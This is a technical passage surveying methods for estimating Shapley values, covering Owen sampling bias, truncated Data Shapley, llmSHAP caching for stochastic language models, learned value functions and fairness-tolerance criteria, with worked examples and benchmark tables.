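| Pseudocode as printed | 0.625 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| Simpson's rule | 0.333 | 0.333 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 4 | 1 |

Simpson's rule counts the middle point four times as much as each end point. On three points it is exact for polynomials up to degree 3. Since e_i is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, Simpson's rule gives the exact Shapley values for up to four players. With five players it can be inexact. For example, in the unanimity game on all five, it gives each player 0.208 instead of 0.2.

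The third row of the table comes from an error in Okhrati and Lipani's pseudocode, which loops over Q + 1 grid points but divides the sum by QM instead of (Q + 1)M. Every estimate is therefore too large by a factor of (Q + 1)/Q. For example, a dummy player who always adds 2 gets 3 when Q = 2 and 2.02 when Q = 100. In *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) use as many points as they divide by, which they say matches the code released with Okhrati and Lipani's paper.

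The pseudocode has another slip. It draws one random set for all players but does not remove the player whose contribution it is measuring. If the set already contains that player's feature, the printed formula adds the feature's value to the input a second time. A program that counted such draws as zero would multiply e_i(t) by 1 − t. In the unanimity game, even an infinitely fine grid would then give 1/12 instead of 1/3. Pollmann and Staudacher's version removes the player from the set first.

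### How large the bias is

Pollmann and Staudacher used an example with three grid points to prove that Owen sampling is biased. At t = 0 the player joins the empty coalition, and at t = 1 the player joins everyone else. At t = 1/2 all coalitions of the others are equally likely, so the player's expected contribution is the Banzhaf value. The estimator averages the player's contributions at these three points. In a majority vote of three, the expected contributions are 0, 0 and 1/2, so each voter gets 1/6 on average, half the Shapley value.

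The proof covers only this grid, but Pollmann and Staudacher argue from the form of the estimator that the bias persists on any finite grid. The unanimity game confirms this. With Q + 1 points, the plain average of t² is exactly 1/3 + 1/(6Q) and the trapezoid rule gives 1/3 + 1/(6Q²), so neither equals 1/3 for any finite Q. The second formula also shows that the trapezoid rule is biased, which Pollmann and Staudacher assumed without analysing the rule.

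With many players, a coarse grid can miss whole ranges of coalition sizes. In a vote among 101 equal voters, each voter's Shapley value is 1/101, or 0.0099, whatever the quota. On a grid of five points, the random coalitions have sizes close to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. If a motion needs 13 votes, a voter decides the outcome only when exactly 12 others are present. This almost never happens on the grid, so the plain average converges to 0.00013. If the motion needs 26 votes, the average converges to 0.018, nearly twice the correct value.

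Increasing Q alone is enough for convergence, because the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/Q and the draws at different grid points are independent. Okhrati and Lipani state the result for Q and M growing together, but their experiments rightly keep M at 2 and put the rest of the budget into Q.

### A random time removes the bias

If the program draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 for each coalition, the probability of getting a particular coalition of s other players is

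∫₀¹ t^s (1 − t)^{n−s−1} dt = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!,

which is exactly its weight in the Shapley value. The estimates are therefore unbiased for any number of draws. Pollmann and Staudacher point out that the random time is then a detour, since a program can draw a coalition size directly and get the same estimator with the same variance. When all players share the draws, it is also the estimator that Kolpaczki and colleagues use to compare players against a common coalition.

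The biased grid had lower mean squared errors than unbiased random times in all five of Pollmann and Staudacher's tests: an airport-cost game with 100 players, a voting game with 50, and three prediction models. The grid's evenly spaced points reduce the variance, and its bias stayed small because the number of points grew with the budget.

One way to get both advantages is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and draw one random time from each. This is unbiased and did about as well as the grid. Sampling each coalition size separately did best in all five tests, but it needs enough draws to cover every size for every player. In the airport game, it took about 70,000 evaluations before at least half of the runs had this coverage.

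### The leverage-enhanced Owen method

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) keeps a fixed grid but applies Simpson's rule to it. The grid has 11 points when there are fewer than 20 features. The two end points need no sampling. At each point in between, the method chooses coalition sizes with probabilities proportional to t^s (1 − t)^{n−1−s}, which favours small coalitions when t is below 1/2 and large ones when it is above. It then reweights the marginal contributions to correct for this choice.

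The correction relies on the number of coalitions evaluated at each size being proportional to these probabilities, and even then it has the error of Simpson's rule. Two steps in the method break this proportion. It evaluates all coalitions of a size if there are at most 100 of them and the size receives at least one draw, and it skips sizes whose share of the draws rounds down to zero. The reweighting ignores both steps. Liu, Parilina and Zhao therefore prove that their estimator is unbiased for a semivalue other than the Shapley value. Its weights A_s depend only on the number of players and the settings, and with the default settings they favour the smallest and largest coalitions.

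A game with four players is an extreme case, in which the default budget gives each grid point between the ends a single draw. That draw goes to the empty coalition when t < 1/2 and to the coalition of all the other players when t > 1/2. At t = 1/2, the four coalition sizes tie. In the machine game, A gets between 2.6 and 3.4, depending on how the program breaks the tie, and B and C get at most 0.27 each.

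The default settings cap the budget at 2^{n−1} draws, here 8. Raising this cap would not help. Once every size receives a draw at every point, the method evaluates all the coalitions. The weight of size s between the end points then becomes proportional to the square of the number of coalitions of that size. As a result, A gets 4.68, and B and C get 1.68 each, a total of 8.04 for a job that pays 6. The larger budget moves the estimates from below the Shapley values to above them. The method is exact in additive games, where the weights make no difference.

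Liu, Parilina and Zhao judge credits by the feature ranking they produce, because people mostly use the credits to rank features. They do not regard closeness to the Shapley value as the right test for their purpose. In their games, a coalition's worth is the performance of a model retrained on only those features, so each evaluation takes a full training run. To score a ranking, they remove the top-ranked feature, retrain the model, record the drop in performance, and continue down the list. The score is the sum of the drops, with each drop counting 0.8 times as much as the one before.

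They could compute the exact Shapley values in four cases, using two data sets and two kinds of model (LightGBM, which builds decision trees, and TabM, a neural network):

| Deletion score | Material strength, LightGBM | Material strength, TabM | Income, LightGBM | Income, TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.5320 | 0.4912 | 0.0700 | 0.0543 |
| Leverage-enhanced Owen | 0.5319 | 0.4925 | 0.0732 | 0.0543 |
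| Best of all methods tested | 0.5320 | 0.4987 | 0.0732 | 0.0573 |

The exact Shapley values came first in only one of the four cases. The new method scored about as well or better, and in the first case it took 15 seconds instead of nearly 12 minutes. On a crime data set with 121 features, too many for exact values, the new method came first with TabM and second with LightGBM. But most of the score gaps between it and the exact values are tiny, and each score is a single number with no range over repeated runs.

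A deletion test also measures something other than fair credit. Suppose a model gains 10 from having either or both of two duplicate features, X and Y, and 4.9 from a third feature, Z. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4.9. Removing X, then Y, then Z lowers the gain by 0, 10 and 4.9, for a score of 11.1. Removing Z first scores 11.3, although Z has the smallest Shapley value. Deletion is a reasonable test for choosing which features to keep, but it doesn't check whether the amounts are right, which matters when they are used to divide money or have to add up to a prediction.

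### Stopping each order early

When the players are training examples, the last ones added in an order usually change the model's accuracy very little, yet each may require retraining. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, avoid this retraining by truncating the order. Once the worth of the current coalition is within a chosen tolerance of v(N), their program stops evaluating that order and records a contribution of zero for each remaining example.

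Suppose ten players add 0.1 each, whatever the others do, and the tolerance is 0.15. After eight arrivals the worth is 0.8, so the program continues. After nine it is 0.9, which is within 0.15 of the full worth of 1, so the last player gets no credit. Each player comes last in a tenth of all orders, so every estimate converges to 0.09 instead of 0.1. After 100 orders the standard error is about 0.003, so an estimate of 0.09 would have a 95% interval of 0.084 to 0.096, which excludes the true value.

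In the limit, truncation keeps symmetry and the null-player axiom but breaks efficiency, since the credits here add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Dummy players get a tenth less than they should. Truncation also breaks linearity. If every coalition's worth doubles, the gap before the last arrival is 0.2, so the program no longer stops early, and each player gets exactly 0.2 instead of twice 0.09.

The total is always off by less than the tolerance. The same limit applies to each player's estimate if adding players never lowers the worth, because the skipped contributions are then non-negative and sum to less than the tolerance. In the machine game, any tolerance up to 6 causes no error, since the program stops only when the job is already possible and nobody can add anything. But when contributions can cancel, the tolerance doesn't limit individual errors. If one feature adds 0.2 to a prediction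 and another subtracts 0.2, then v(N) = v(∅), so the program stops before the first arrival and both features get zero in every order.

*DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) replaces sampling with an approximation that improves as the number of data owners grows. It values whole data sets when a coalition's worth depends on a single quantity, such as the amount of data it holds. The data that arrive before owner i can add up to many different amounts. DU-Shapley replaces these with evenly spaced amounts, from nothing to everything the others own, and averages what i's data would add to each. For a given group of owners, the error is fixed because there is nothing more to sample.

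The error can be large in a small group. Suppose a model works only with at least 4 units of data. Owner i has 1 unit, and the other two owners have 1 and 3. Owner i makes the difference only when the owner of 3 units arrives first and i arrives second. This has probability 1/6, so i's Shapley value is 1/6. DU-Shapley uses earlier totals of 0, 2 and 4 units. Adding i's unit to any of these totals doesn't change whether the model works, so i gets zero.

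### When the same coalition gives different answers

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a coalition of inputs may have no single worth. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which Shapley axioms still hold in this case. In their experiment, the players are the symptoms in a prompt that asks for a likely diagnosis. The worth of a coalition is the similarity between the model's answer when given only those symptoms and its answer to the full prompt.

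Their standard method goes through every coalition for every symptom and queries the model again each time the formula needs a coalition's worth. Only the model's answers are random, since no orders or coalitions are sampled, but the credits still may not add up. In the exact calculation, a coalition's worth counts positively for its members and negatively for the other players, and these terms cancel in the total. They no longer cancel if they come from different answers. With four players and independent noise of standard deviation τ in each answer, the total varies around its expected amount with a standard deviation of 1.15τ.

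Complete walks through random orders largely avoid this because they use each intermediate answer twice, once added and once subtracted. So the credits add up to the average worth observed for the full prompt minus the average for the empty one.

Naudot and colleagues' remedy is to cache the first answer for each coalition and reuse it wherever the formula needs that coalition. The stored numbers form an ordinary game, and the exact Shapley values of that game satisfy all the axioms. Caching also cuts the number of queries for four players from 64 to 16.

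The paper states that the standard method satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom even without caching, but the proofs depend on what the program happens to observe. In the proofs, a symptom is a null player only if adding it leaves every observed worth unchanged. If the answers vary, a symptom that makes no difference on average almost never meets this condition, and it generally gets some credit.

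Symmetry can fail even when the observed condition holds. Suppose there are two symptoms, and the worth is always 0 when at most one is present and randomly 0 or 1 when both are. The two symptoms are interchangeable, and every observation is consistent with that. But the program queries the full prompt once for each symptom. If the first query gives 1 and the second gives 0, the first symptom gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. Caching prevents this by using one answer for both.

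### What caching costs

The axioms hold for the cached answers, which may not be typical of the model. Suppose four players include D, who makes no difference on average, and each cached worth contains independent noise of standard deviation τ. D's credit combines all 16 cached worths. Each coalition without D enters with its Shapley weight and a minus sign, and the same coalition with D enters with a plus sign. The squared weights add up to

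2 · (1/16 + 3/144 + 3/144 + 1/16) = 1/3,

so D's credit has a standard deviation of √(1/3) · τ, or about 0.58τ. More orders do not reduce it, because they reuse the same 16 numbers. The estimates converge to the Shapley values of the cached game, in which D is not a null player.

The error per player is smaller in larger games because each credit uses more cached worths. It is 0.22τ with 10 players and 0.10τ with 20, and approaches 2τ/n as the number of players n grows. But the average credit also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the error does not become small relative to the credits.

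With fresh answers in every walk, the noise averages out. D's credit in one order is the difference between two noisy answers, so after m orders the noise in its average credit has a standard deviation of √2 · τ/√m, or 0.14τ after 100 orders. If the program queries the model at every step, including the empty and full prompts, 100 orders take 500 queries. It is better to use those queries to evaluate each of the 16 coalitions 31 times and cache the averages. This reduces D's error to 0.10τ and adds no error from sampling orders, and the resulting credits satisfy all the axioms for the averaged game.

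Naudot and colleagues note that repeated sampling stabilises the credits but does not restore efficiency if the program draws new answers for every term. Caching the averages solves both problems. They also warn that caching may make a model seem less random to users than it is. The spread of the answers behind each average would show how much the model's answers vary.

In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, the cached credits stayed closest to those of the standard method as the number of symptoms changed. The standard method was the benchmark, but its credits also contain noise. For a single player, one run of either method has the same error (0.58τ in the four-player example), so agreement between the two does not show that either is close to the expected values.

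### A sliding window over the prompt

Naudot and colleagues also propose a sliding window to avoid going through all coalitions. With a window of w neighbouring features, the program calculates Shapley values within the window while keeping all features outside it present. It then moves the window along by one feature, repeats the calculation, and averages each feature's results. Because this method uses only large coalitions, it does not give the Shapley value unless the window covers the whole prompt, even if the answers are perfectly repeatable. With a window of one feature, it measures only how much the full set's value drops when that feature is removed. In the machine game, A would then get 6, and B and C would get nothing.

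The paper uses a game on four features, a, b, c and d, to prove that this method violates efficiency and symmetry. The sets {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1, the full set is worth 2, and every other set is worth 0. But the published results for a window of two do not follow from the paper's algorithm, because they leave out the features outside the window, which the algorithm always includes. For the window {a, b}, the algorithm starts from {c, d}, worth 0. Adding only a or only b still gives 0, and adding both gives 2, so each gets 1 instead of the published 1/2. For the window {c, d}, it starts from {a, b}, worth 1. Adding one feature lowers the worth to 0 and then adding the other raises it to 2, so each gets (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 instead of the published 0.

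| Credits | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| From the algorithm | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |

The paper's conclusion still holds. The total is 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c get different credits although they are interchangeable.

### Learned value functions

Another way to save queries is to train a small model to predict the worths and use its predictions when sampling. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this to choose which sentences of a long text to pass to a language model. The sentences are the players, and a network with about three million parameters predicts how useful a set of them is for answering a question. The program uses random orders to estimate each sentence's Shapley value under these predictions, then keeps the sentences with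 the highest estimates.

Let v* be the true value function and v_θ the learned one, and suppose that both stay between 0 and B and never differ by more than ε. Chen, Hou and colleagues proved that after M random orders, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n estimates satisfy

|φ̂_i(v_θ) − φ_i(v*)| ≤ B · √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2ε.

The first term is the sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. The second comes from the linearity of the Shapley value. The difference between the two games is a game whose worths lie between −ε and ε, so each marginal contribution in it, and any average of them, is at most 2ε in size. This limit can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, if the network overestimates the worth of every set that contains a particular sentence by ε and underestimates the worth of every other set by ε, that sentence's credit is off by exactly 2ε.

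With ten sentences, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 0.49 after 50 orders, the number used in the paper's experiments. It falls to 0.1 after about 1,200 orders and keeps shrinking, but the second term stays at 0.1. Independent errors, like the noise in cached answers, would partly cancel, but a trained network's errors can all be in the same direction, for example if it scores every set that contains a certain kind of sentence too low.

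This also limits how well the network can rank sentences. To guarantee that the top K sentences are the right ones, the theorem requires the gap between the K-th and the next true value to exceed 4ε. The number of orders must then be at least

M ≥ 8B² · ln(2n/δ) / (gap − 4ε)².

With the same numbers, the theorem's guarantee requires about 4,800 orders for a gap of 0.3. For a gap of 0.2 or less, it gives no guarantee, however many orders are sampled. Even 0.2 is a large gap if ten sentences share a total of at most 1.

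The hardest part is finding ε. Measuring the true worth of many sets would take too many queries, so Chen, Hou and colleagues train the network only to give supporting sentences higher Shapley values than irrelevant ones. This training doesn't force the predicted worths to be close to the true ones. A network could rank sentences well and still have a large ε, so the bound is little help in judging how accurate its credits are. The researchers therefore mainly test how well the method ranks sentences and how well language models answer questions from the shortened texts.

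Sampling true worths can remove the fixed error, as ProxySHAP's optional correction does. But this requires access to the true game, which the learned function was meant to replace.

### Sampled background data

A similar problem arises with interventional SHAP, which draws the absent features from a data distribution. Programs often replace the distribution with a fixed sample of b rows, called background data. The estimates then converge to the Shapley values of the game those rows define. If the sampled worths are all within ε of the true ones, the credits are within 2ε of the true credits, by the same argument as for a learned function.

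Each background row defines its own baseline game. Because the Shapley value is linear, the credits from the whole background are the average of the credits from these games. If the rows are independent random draws, the credits are right on average over all possible backgrounds. The variance of player i's credit is then its variance across single-row games divided by b, and sampling more orders does not reduce it.

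The model in the earlier example outputs its first feature, which is 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. For an input of 1, that feature's interventional value is 1/2. If 44 of 100 background rows contain a 1, the estimate is 0.56 after the first order and stays there however many more orders are sampled. Its standard error over the orders is zero, but its standard deviation from one background sample to another is 0.05.

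Drawing a new row for each order avoids the fixed error. All features in that order should share the row, so that their credits add up to the prediction minus the model's output for the row. In this example, drawing new rows reduces the standard deviation after 10,000 orders from 0.05 to 0.005.

*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* analyses the corresponding problem in data valuation, where each provider supplies a new random sample for every query, such as a hospital that releases 500 patient records at a time. Each set of samples defines a game with its own Shapley values, and the average over independent games converges to the expected Shapley values. When new records are expensive, the paper proposes reusing records from a finite pool, which reduces the number of requests but leaves an approximation error that depends on the pool.

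A user can also check the background data by repeating the whole calculation with several independent backgrounds and comparing the credits. If the credits differ by much more than their standard errors from sampling orders, most of the error comes from the background, and the next evaluations should use more background rows instead of more orders.

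## How far from fair are the estimates in measured cases?

An inexact estimator breaks at least one axiom, so in practice the size of the deviations matters most. Zhou and colleagues proposed a fairness standard for estimates in 2022 and measured how well several estimators met it. In 2026, other researchers tested sampling in games whose exact values they could calculate. A few thousand random orders gave small errors with seven players but unreliable rankings with 100,000 players.

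### Fairness with tolerances

Zhou and colleagues start from the null-player axiom, symmetry and a third rule, desirability, which requires that a player who contributes at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to some, gets strictly more. For estimates, they allow player i an error of up to t_i = ε₁|φ_i| + ε₂, which combines a relative and an absolute tolerance, and they relax the rules as follows:

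- Nullity: if φ_i = 0, then |φ̂_i| ≤ ε₂.
- Symmetry: if φ_i = φ_j, then |φ̂_i − φ̂_j| ≤ t_i + t_j.
- Desirability: if i contributes at least as much as j to every coalition that contains neither, and more to some, then φ̂_i − φ̂_j > −(t_i + t_j).

Estimates have "probably approximate Shapley fairness" if all three rules hold at once, for all players, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the machine game, the exact values of A, B, C and D are 4, 1, 1 and 0. Setting both ε₁ and ε₂ to 0.1 gives tolerances of 0.5 for A, 0.2 each for B and C, and 0.1 for D. The estimates for B and C may then differ by up to 0.4. A's estimate may be almost 0.7 below B's, although A's exact value is 3 higher.

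This definition is too weak to guarantee fair credit. A program that gives every player zero, without evaluating any coalitions, satisfies all three rules for any positive tolerances. The definition leaves out efficiency and linearity. Adding efficiency would exclude this program but still wouldn't guarantee fair credit. For example, without D, an equal split gives A, B and C 2 each. The total is right, B and C get the same amount, and A gets no less than anyone else, but A gets half of what it should.

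The nullity rule also differs from the null-player axiom because it covers every player whose Shapley value is zero. For example, a word that adds 1 when a second word is present and subtracts 1 when a third is present has a Shapley value of zero but is not a null player, so the axiom does not apply to it. After 100 random orders, the estimate for this word has a standard deviation of 0.058. The symmetry rule is also broader than the original symmetry axiom, because it covers any two players with equal values, even if they are not interchangeable.

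The proof of the guarantee uses a stronger condition, |φ̂_i − φ_i| ≤ t_i for every player. This condition implies the three relaxed rules and excludes the all-zero answer when the tolerances are small. It also limits how far the estimates can deviate from efficiency and linearity. In the machine game, it keeps the total within 1 of the correct 6. It would be a better definition than the three rules.

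### The fidelity score

To estimate how likely the condition is to hold, Zhou and colleagues define a fidelity score for each player:

f_i = (|φ_i| + ξ)² / Var(φ̂_i), with ξ = ε₂/ε₁.

This is a signal-to-noise ratio, with ξ added so that players whose value is zero can have different scores. Since t_i = ε₁(|φ_i| + ξ), Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that player i's error exceeds t_i to 1/(ε₁² f_i). Let f be the lowest score among the n players. If the players share random orders, a union bound gives

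δ = n / (ε₁² f).

If the estimates are independent, the probabilities of success multiply, and

δ = 1 − (1 − 1/(ε₁² f))^n.

Each new draw for a player adds a fixed amount to that player's score. Solving for the total number of marginal contributions gives a budget of order n²/(ε₁²δ) for shared orders and n/(ε₁² · [1 − (1 − δ)^{1/n}]) for independent estimates. The second budget also grows like n², not linearly as Zhou and colleagues describe it, because the term in square brackets shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With δ = 0.05, independent estimates need at most 2.5% fewer marginal contributions than shared orders. But they no longer sum exactly to the total, and with many players they require nearly twice as many evaluations.

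In the machine game with tolerances of 0.1, each draw adds 3.1 to A's score and 0.8 each to B's and C's. For 95% confidence, the lowest score has to reach 8,000, which takes 10,000 shared orders, or about 9,800 separate draws per player. The normal approximation gives only about 630 orders. Most of this gap comes from using Chebyshev's inequality, as does the n² growth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that n² seems necessary for shared orders because there are about n² pairs of players, but their proof only requires each of the n estimates to be close to its exact value. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with a factor of ln(2n/δ) in place of n/δ, so the budget grows only like n log n if the tolerances and the ranges of the contributions stay fixed.

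In practice, users have to estimate the score from the sample. Zhou and colleagues tested whether these estimates indicate accuracy, using 50 training examples at a time. With ξ = 0.001, the rank correlation between score and accuracy was about 0.68 on a breast-cancer data set and 0.55 on a diabetes data set. With larger values of ξ, the correlation on the breast-cancer data became negative. The right value also depends on the game's units, because ξ is an amount of credit.

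### Greedy active estimation

The guarantee depends on the lowest score, so a program can improve it by spending its evaluations where the score is lowest. Zhou and colleagues call their method greedy active estimation:

1. Draw a small pilot sample of random orders and record every player's marginal contributions.
2. For each player, use the pilot to choose a probability q(c) for each coalition size c. Sizes where the player's contributions were large get higher probabilities.
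3. Calculate each player's fidelity score from the mean and variance of the contributions so far.
4. Take the player with the lowest score, draw a size from q and then a random coalition of that size, and evaluate the player's marginal contribution to it.
5. Divide the contribution by n·q(c), which corrects for the uneven choice of sizes, and update the player's average and score.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

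In theory, the best q(c) is proportional to the root mean square of the player's contributions at size c. For A in the machine game, this means never drawing the empty coalition, because A adds nothing to it, and drawing coalitions of size 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36. The variance of a single draw falls from 8 to 1.8 for A and from 5 to 2 for B.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of contributions, greedy selection gives the highest possible minimum score. But they measure every method's computation by the number of contributions, and complete walks need fewer evaluations for each one. With 300 evaluations in the machine game, the minimum score is 80 for complete walks, 71 for greedy selection alone, and about 141 for greedy selection with the best probabilities for the sizes. The choice of sizes therefore matters more here than the choice of players.

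The published algorithm can also permanently stop sampling a player. Suppose the pilot has 20 orders and B gets nothing in any of them, which has a probability of 2.6%. B's sample variance is then zero and its score is infinite, so the algorithm never selects B again. B's estimate stays at 0 instead of 1, however large the budget. The same can happen to C. The estimates are therefore neither consistent nor unbiased in this game. The paper's proof of unbiasedness treats the number of draws for each player as fixed, but the algorithm chooses it from the data. Reserving a small share of the draws for every player would prevent players from being dropped this way.

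Coalition sizes can cause a similar problem. If the pilot shows no contributions at some size, the learned probability for that size is zero. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues mix the learned probabilities with equal ones, using a setting α that gives the equal ones a share of α/(1 + α). At α = 0 the probabilities come from the pilot alone, and at α = 5 the equal probabilities make up five sixths of the mix.

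### Two copies of the same example

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues picked 50 training examples at random and copied each one once, for a total of 100 players. The worth of a coalition was the test accuracy of a logistic regression trained on it. They gave every method 20 pilot orders and a further budget of 2,000 marginal contributions, or 20 per example. They ran each test ten times, on artificial data and on a data set of forest types.

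Copies make a good test because their exact values are equal, so any difference between their estimates is error. A pair failed if the two estimates differed by more than ε₁|φ_i| + ε₂, half the difference allowed by the relaxed symmetry rule. On the artificial data, greedy active estimation had fewer failing pairs than permutation sampling, stratified sampling, Owen sampling, Sobol points and KernelSHAP. Its lowest fidelity score rose with the budget, while the lowest scores of the other methods stayed close to zero.

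On the forest data, the paper reports a different measure, which divides the larger estimate in each pair by the smaller and sums these ratios over all pairs. Greedy active estimation again did better, but the measure has a flaw. If one copy gets 0.01 and the other gets −0.01, their ratio is −1, which counts as better than the ratio of 1 for two equal estimates.

The experiment supports the method but doesn't test the guarantee. With 100 players and ε₁ = 0.1, the lowest score must be about 200,000 for a failure probability of 5%. Reaching that score after 40 draws per player would require a single contribution to typically vary by less than 1/70 of the player's value.

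### Credit for nearly worthless examples

A separate test used 20 examples from the breast-cancer data. Zhou and colleagues scaled the credits to add up to 1 and then summed the errors over all examples whose value was at most 0.01 in size:

| Method | Summed error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Stratified sampling | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Sobol points | 0.063 | 0.006 |
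| Owen sampling | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| KernelSHAP, unbiased version | 0.644 | 0.115 |
| Greedy active, α = 0 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Greedy active, α = 5 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Greedy active, α = 100 | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The best greedy variant beats permutation sampling by about 1.4 standard errors, which could be due to chance. KernelSHAP's error is about 30 times that of permutation sampling, because a null player's credit cancels only on average over the sampled coalitions. Zhou and colleagues tested the unbiased version of KernelSHAP partly because they thought the original was less efficient, although Covert and Lee had found it more efficient.

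*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) tested the Shapley axioms on explanations of a model that answers questions about images. The 32 inputs had 802 players in all. For each input, the researchers drew 32 coalitions and measured what each absent player would add. KernelSHAP's estimates, based on 1,500 sampled coalitions, deviated from the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms. The efficiency gap is unexpected because KernelSHAP's fit normally makes the estimates add up to the correct total. One possible cause is that the program gave the full and empty coalitions a large weight instead of fitting them exactly.

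The researchers describe these checks as approximate. With about 25 players per input, each player can join roughly 17 million coalitions, and the test covers at most 32 of them. A player who adds almost nothing to the tested coalitions may still add significantly to others.

### Ten participants who share a reward

Zhou and colleagues also valued whole data sets and the participants in joint training. The table compares permutation sampling with greedy active estimation at α = 5 in four tests with ten players. The last two columns give the average number of player pairs, out of 45, that each method put in the wrong order.

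| Test | Average error, permutation | Average error, greedy | Wrong pairs, permutation | Wrong pairs, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 3.9% | 2.1% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Hotel reviews | 3.5% | 1.2% | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Handwritten digits, similar data for all | 13% | 6.0% | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| Handwritten digits, different digits for each | 13% | 5.9% | 6.8 | 2.6 |

When all participants have similar data, their exact values are almost equal. Both methods put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, which is no better than guessing, even though greedy active estimation halves the average error. When the participants have different digits, the average errors are the same, but both methods order most pairs correctly. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends on the gaps between the participants' values as well as on the errors.

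The pilot also affects the error. On the credit-card data, the mean squared error was 0.0215 at α = 0, eight times that of permutation sampling, and 0.0007 at α = 5. Sampling was unnecessary in all of these tests, since ten players have only 1,024 coalitions and each method used 1,300 marginal contributions.

### Seven databases with known values

*Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (Ackölf and Sparks, 2026) describes a game in which all the worths are known. The players are seven databases of computed material properties, which a program uses to help rank seven families of compounds by their measured band gap, an electronic property. The worth of a set of databases is the agreement between the program's ranking and the measured order (Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), averaged over the first half of the measurement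 budget. Ackölf and Sparks ran all 128 subsets ten times each. The agreement was 0.695 with no databases and 0.737 with all seven, so the Shapley values sum to 0.042. Individual values range from −0.029 to 0.054, and the one closest to zero is −0.005.

They then compared sampled estimates with these exact values, mostly in 50 repeats per setting. Some runs stopped each order early, once the worth was within a set tolerance of the full worth:

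| Orders | Tolerance, as a share of the total gain | Median largest error | Repeats with a wrong sign | Worths looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | none | 0.0099 | 16 of 50 | 147 |
| 21 | 25% | 0.0156 | 18 of 50 | 113 |
| 1,000 | none | 0.0014 | 0 of 50 | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.0039 | 0 of 50 | 6,425 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.0089 | 0 of 50 | 5,323 |
| 3,000 | none | 0.00086 | – | 21,000 |

Without early stopping, the errors shrink almost exactly in proportion to 1/√m, as the theory predicts. At 3,000 orders, the median largest error is 2% of the total gain and 17% of the smallest value. At 21 orders, or three per player, at least one harmful database gets a positive credit or a helpful one gets a negative credit in a third of the repeats.

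Sampling saves little here. A sample of 21 orders visits on average about 74 of the 128 subsets, and 1,000 orders visit nearly all of them. Running all 128 is enough to calculate the exact values, so Ackölf and Sparks recommend full enumeration for games with few players.

Early stopping does badly because adding databases can make the ranking worse. The best set of three reaches 0.851, compared with 0.737 for the full set. The worth can therefore rise past 0.737 partway through an order and fall back later. A program that stops at the first crossing leaves out all later gains and losses. Even a tolerance of 1% nearly triples the median error at 1,000 orders and avoids only 8% of the lookups. With a tolerance of 0.0216, about half of the total gain, early stopping biases values by up to 0.019.

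Two of the databases, both from SNUMAT, rank the families identically, so they have the same exact value, 0.054. Ackölf and Sparks write that no number of sampled orders can strictly rank the two. A sample will usually put one ahead by chance, as with B and C.

Sampling error is also small compared with the other uncertainties in this game. In a follow-up version with eight databases, the 95% interval for each SNUMAT database ran from 0.027 to 0.074, because the worths varied among the ten runs. Changing the rules so that identical rankings shared one vote, instead of having one each, lowered the value of each SNUMAT database from 0.051 to 0.032, which is more than 20 times the median largest error at 3,000 orders.

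### 100,000 training points

Exact values are rarely available for large games, but *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate them for one type of model. The model predicts a number by averaging the K nearest training points, with larger weights for nearer ones. The algorithm groups the subsets of training points whose K nearest points have the same total weight, so the average has the same denominator throughout each group. With K = 5 and 100,000 training points, calculating the exact values takes 8.5 seconds per predicted point.

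In a comparison of rankings on real data sets, permutation sampling was given the same computing time and ten validation points. Kendall's τ fell from 0.93 with 150 training points to 0.34 with 100,000, where about a third of all pairs were in the wrong order. With 100 validation points, τ was 0.64 for the largest sets. The time limit does not fully explain the decline, because τ was only 0.45 at 100,000 points with a fixed 3,000 orders. Two separate runs of 3,000 orders disagreed on 11% of the top tenth of points in the smallest sets and on 62% in the largest.

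How the model works explains much of this. A training point changes a prediction only if it becomes one of the five nearest neighbours. For the i-th nearest point, this happens only when fewer than five nearer points arrive before it, and the probability of that is 5/i. The 50,000th nearest point therefore contributes in one order out of 10,000 on average. Over 3,000 orders, it has a 74% chance of never contributing to that prediction, in which case its estimate is exactly zero.

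These errors matter little for some uses. When Lyu and Peng altered the target values of a tenth of the training points by three standard deviations, sampling found the altered points as well as the exact values did. Exact values also had no clear advantage for choosing the most or least valuable points to remove before refitting the model. In the 2022 experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that most methods, though not KernelSHAP, did about equally well at choosing points to add or remove.

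### Paying providers and ranking features

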